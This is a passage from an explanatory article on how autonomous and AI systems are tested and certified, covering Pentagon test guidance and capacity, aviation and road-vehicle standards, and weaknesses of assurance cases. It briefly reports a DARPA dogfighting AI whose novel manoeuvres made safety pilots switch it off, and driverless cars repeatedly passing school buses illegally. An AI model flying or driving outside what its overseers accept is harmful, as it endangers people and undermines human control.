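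Simulations can also leave out whether a pilot will let an AI program keep flying. *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a dogfighting program developed by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a US military research agency. The program easily beat a human pilot in simulation. When it flew a real aircraft, the safety pilots kept switching it off, often because of the same novel behaviours that had excited its developers. It is unclear from the article whether the manoeuvres were actually dangerous.

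### The Pentagon's guidebook

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook lists 15 challenges in testing autonomous systems and 29 methods for addressing them, and a table shows which methods help with which challenges. The guidebook recommends 15 of the methods for test coverage, including simulation, formal verification, runtime assurance and monitoring after the military has accepted a system. According to the table, assurance cases help with 13 of the 15 challenges.

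The table helps a test team find options, but it does not show how much each method helps. It lists an overall process that combines the other methods as helping with all 15 challenges, but the description of that process explains the benefit for only six. The guidebook is advisory and leaves out decision aids that do not act physically, so it would not cover a software agent that only recommends military plans.

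The department holds that no single method can provide enough evidence, because testers have to trade completeness against accuracy. Simulations can cover huge numbers of situations only by simplifying them, while exercises with real equipment are accurate but too expensive to repeat in many situations. The department therefore recommends that testers start with many cheap tests on single components, then drop the conditions in which a component is already known to fail or to succeed easily, and use the expensive tests on the rest.

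This saves money, but it relies on the cheap tests to identify the easy conditions correctly, which Mullins's simulator did not always do. Testers could guard against such errors by running a few expensive tests in conditions that look easy. The selected tests also no longer match the operational profile, so testers must reweight the results before estimating a failure rate from them.

Task-based certification extends permission in stages. Testers divide a mission into tasks, choose measures such as accuracy, time and safety, and run realistic scenarios. The system receives permission only for the tasks it performs well enough. The delivery robot might start on wide pavements in daylight, then gain permission to cross side roads, and later to work at night. Each stage limits the public's exposure to unproven behaviour and produces field data for the next.

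Certificates for separate tasks do not necessarily cover their combination. A robot that has qualified to cross roads in daylight and to use pavements at night has not shown that it can cross roads at night. Software written for a new task may also change how the robot performs an old one, so the robot may need to be retested on tasks it was already certified for. The department acknowledges that judging complex decisions can be subjective and that building realistic scenarios takes considerable resources.

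### Does the Pentagon have the capacity?

Several reviews had already questioned whether the US military could carry out such tests. In 2023, the Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees testing under realistic conditions before full production, found that no test range was ready to test fully autonomous or AI systems realistically, according to Inside Defense. The office was still short of suitable facilities, tools and expertise for technologies such as AI, according to its last annual report before the guidebook appeared (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*).

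*Safe and Effective*, a March 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, warns of "hidden AI", meaning AI components that testers and users do not know a system contains, and proposes contracts that require developers to disclose them. It also calls for shared, validated simulation tools, so that programmes do not each build their own, and for measures that let testers assess principles such as "equitability". At the report's launch, Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's former AI centre, said that the department "is not well postured yet" to test AI. He considered its testers the best in the world for systems that change every few years, but expected AI updates to arrive within hours or days.

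Since then, the operational test office has lost about half its authorised civilian posts. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives figures that add up to 89 posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Although the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, the number per post rose from about three before the cuts to nearly four in January 2026.

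GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. These figures cover oversight of all kinds of weapons, not the separate teams in the armed services that run the tests, so they do not measure how much AI testing takes place. But they suggest that fewer independent experts will be available to question the test results.

Policy has also moved towards speed. In a strategy memo of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. The memo set up a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and called for the latest AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release. The board cannot waive the legal requirement for the operational test office to approve plans for operational tests of major weapons programmes.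 Smaller and classified programmes have less protection, and GAO asked whether they need explicit requirements too.

Shanahan made a military case for speed, arguing that an AI system without regular updates could become worse than none during a war, but he also warned that competition with China might lead the military to cut testing short. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that programmes often blame testing for delays that began with unrealistic plans. If so, cutting tests would hide the faults without removing them. GAO instead recommends involving testers earlier and testing in repeated rounds. The department agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five.

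### Standards for aircraft and road vehicles

Civil regulators and standards bodies have to decide how much evidence to demand for each system. In aviation, they have long demanded more when a failure would be more severe. DO-178C, the main standard for conventional aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would have minor effects.

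The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also considers autonomy. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human involvement. The guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2, and the objectives a developer must meet depend on both the level and how critical the function is. Developers must also define the conditions in which a learned component will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. EASA proposed more formal specifications in November 2025.

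For road vehicles, ISO 26262 deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard for severity from 1 to 3, for how often the situation arises from 1 to 4, and for how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm from 1 to 3. A common shortcut is to add the ratings:

safety level = severity + exposure + difficulty of control.

A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the most demanding. Suppose a fault could kill someone in everyday driving, which scores 3 for severity and 4 for exposure. If a driver could easily correct it, that adds 1, so the total is 8 and the level is B. If there is no driver and nobody else can prevent the harm, that adds 3, so the total is 10 and the level is D. Autonomy can therefore raise the level even though the formula has no term for it.

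UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in the United States in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. It lists topics that developers must address and calls for independent assessment, but sets no required mileage or pass mark. The UN rules for driverless systems adopted in June 2026 also rely on a safety case.

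| Approach | Do demands rise with autonomy? | With severity? | With complexity of inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | Yes, by level | Yes | Indirectly, because the data must represent more conditions |
| ISO 26262 | Indirectly, if nobody can correct a fault | Yes | No direct rating |
| UL 4600 | It starts from full automation | Through the risks in the safety case | Through the hazards and conditions the case must cover |

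None of the three has a scale that rises with the number of sensors. This is partly reasonable, because the number of representative trials needed for a given failure limit does not depend on the number of inputs. But extra inputs make it harder to show that the trials are representative. A developer could therefore add several sensors, and make testing harder, without moving to a stricter level.

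Adler and Klaes argue that severity levels are poorly suited to learned components. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety functions, the strictest level allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. They put the error rate of neural networks on common classification tasks between one in ten and one in 1,000, so even the best networks would fail ten times too often. Standards bodies could list approved AI methods for each level, but nobody has shown that these would work as well as the established methods do for ordinary software. Adler and Klaes therefore prefer an assurance case that justifies the methods chosen for each system.

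### Objections to assurance cases

The people who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that this encourages confirmation bias, because they look for evidence that the system is safe rather than for ways it could cause harm. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades, and that they had missed serious dangers.

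Defenders of the method reply that authors should record defeaters and that independent reviewers should look for more. Both measures help only if the reviewers are willing to challenge the developer. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, whom the review criticised.

Another objection is that nobody knows how much confidence to place in a completed case. If an argument depends on ten sub-claims, each with 95% confidence, the confidence that all ten are true is only guaranteed to be at least 50%. Raising each to 99.5% would raise that minimum to 95%, and for sub-claims that rest on failure-free tests, this takes only about 77% more trials. But extra trials reduce only the risk of an unlucky sample. Engineers who test the robot's brakes only on clean pavement will not learn how they perform on wet leaves, however many trials they run. An assessor can assign a probability to such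 a doubt, but only by judgement. The Department of Defense lists the difficulty of calculating overall confidence among the method's limitations.

The developer also chooses most of the evidence. Suppose a robot's true collision rate is one in 1,000, which gives it a 5% chance of passing the test of 2,995 trips. A developer who runs the test 14 times has about a 51% chance of at least one pass, and could report only that run. An assessor can prevent this by agreeing on the test plan in advance and requiring the results of every run. Compulsory crash reports also help, because they include evidence that the developer would not have chosen.

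Adler and Klaes point out that a checklist also rests on an argument, but leaves it unstated. Older standards are based on the assumption that safety functions will be fairly simple, such as an emergency stop. An auditor who checks the required documents for a robot that plans its own evasive manoeuvres may not notice that this assumption no longer holds. In an assurance case, the developer has to state the assumption, so a reviewer can dispute it.

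Evidence from use can also disprove a claim. Under UL 4600, developers choose indicators that would reveal when part of the safety case is wrong. For a claim that a driverless car waits for school buses, one indicator is the number of times it passes a bus illegally. Waymo's cars did this repeatedly in autumn 2025 without causing a collision, so the indicator could have prompted a review of the safety case before any child was hurt.
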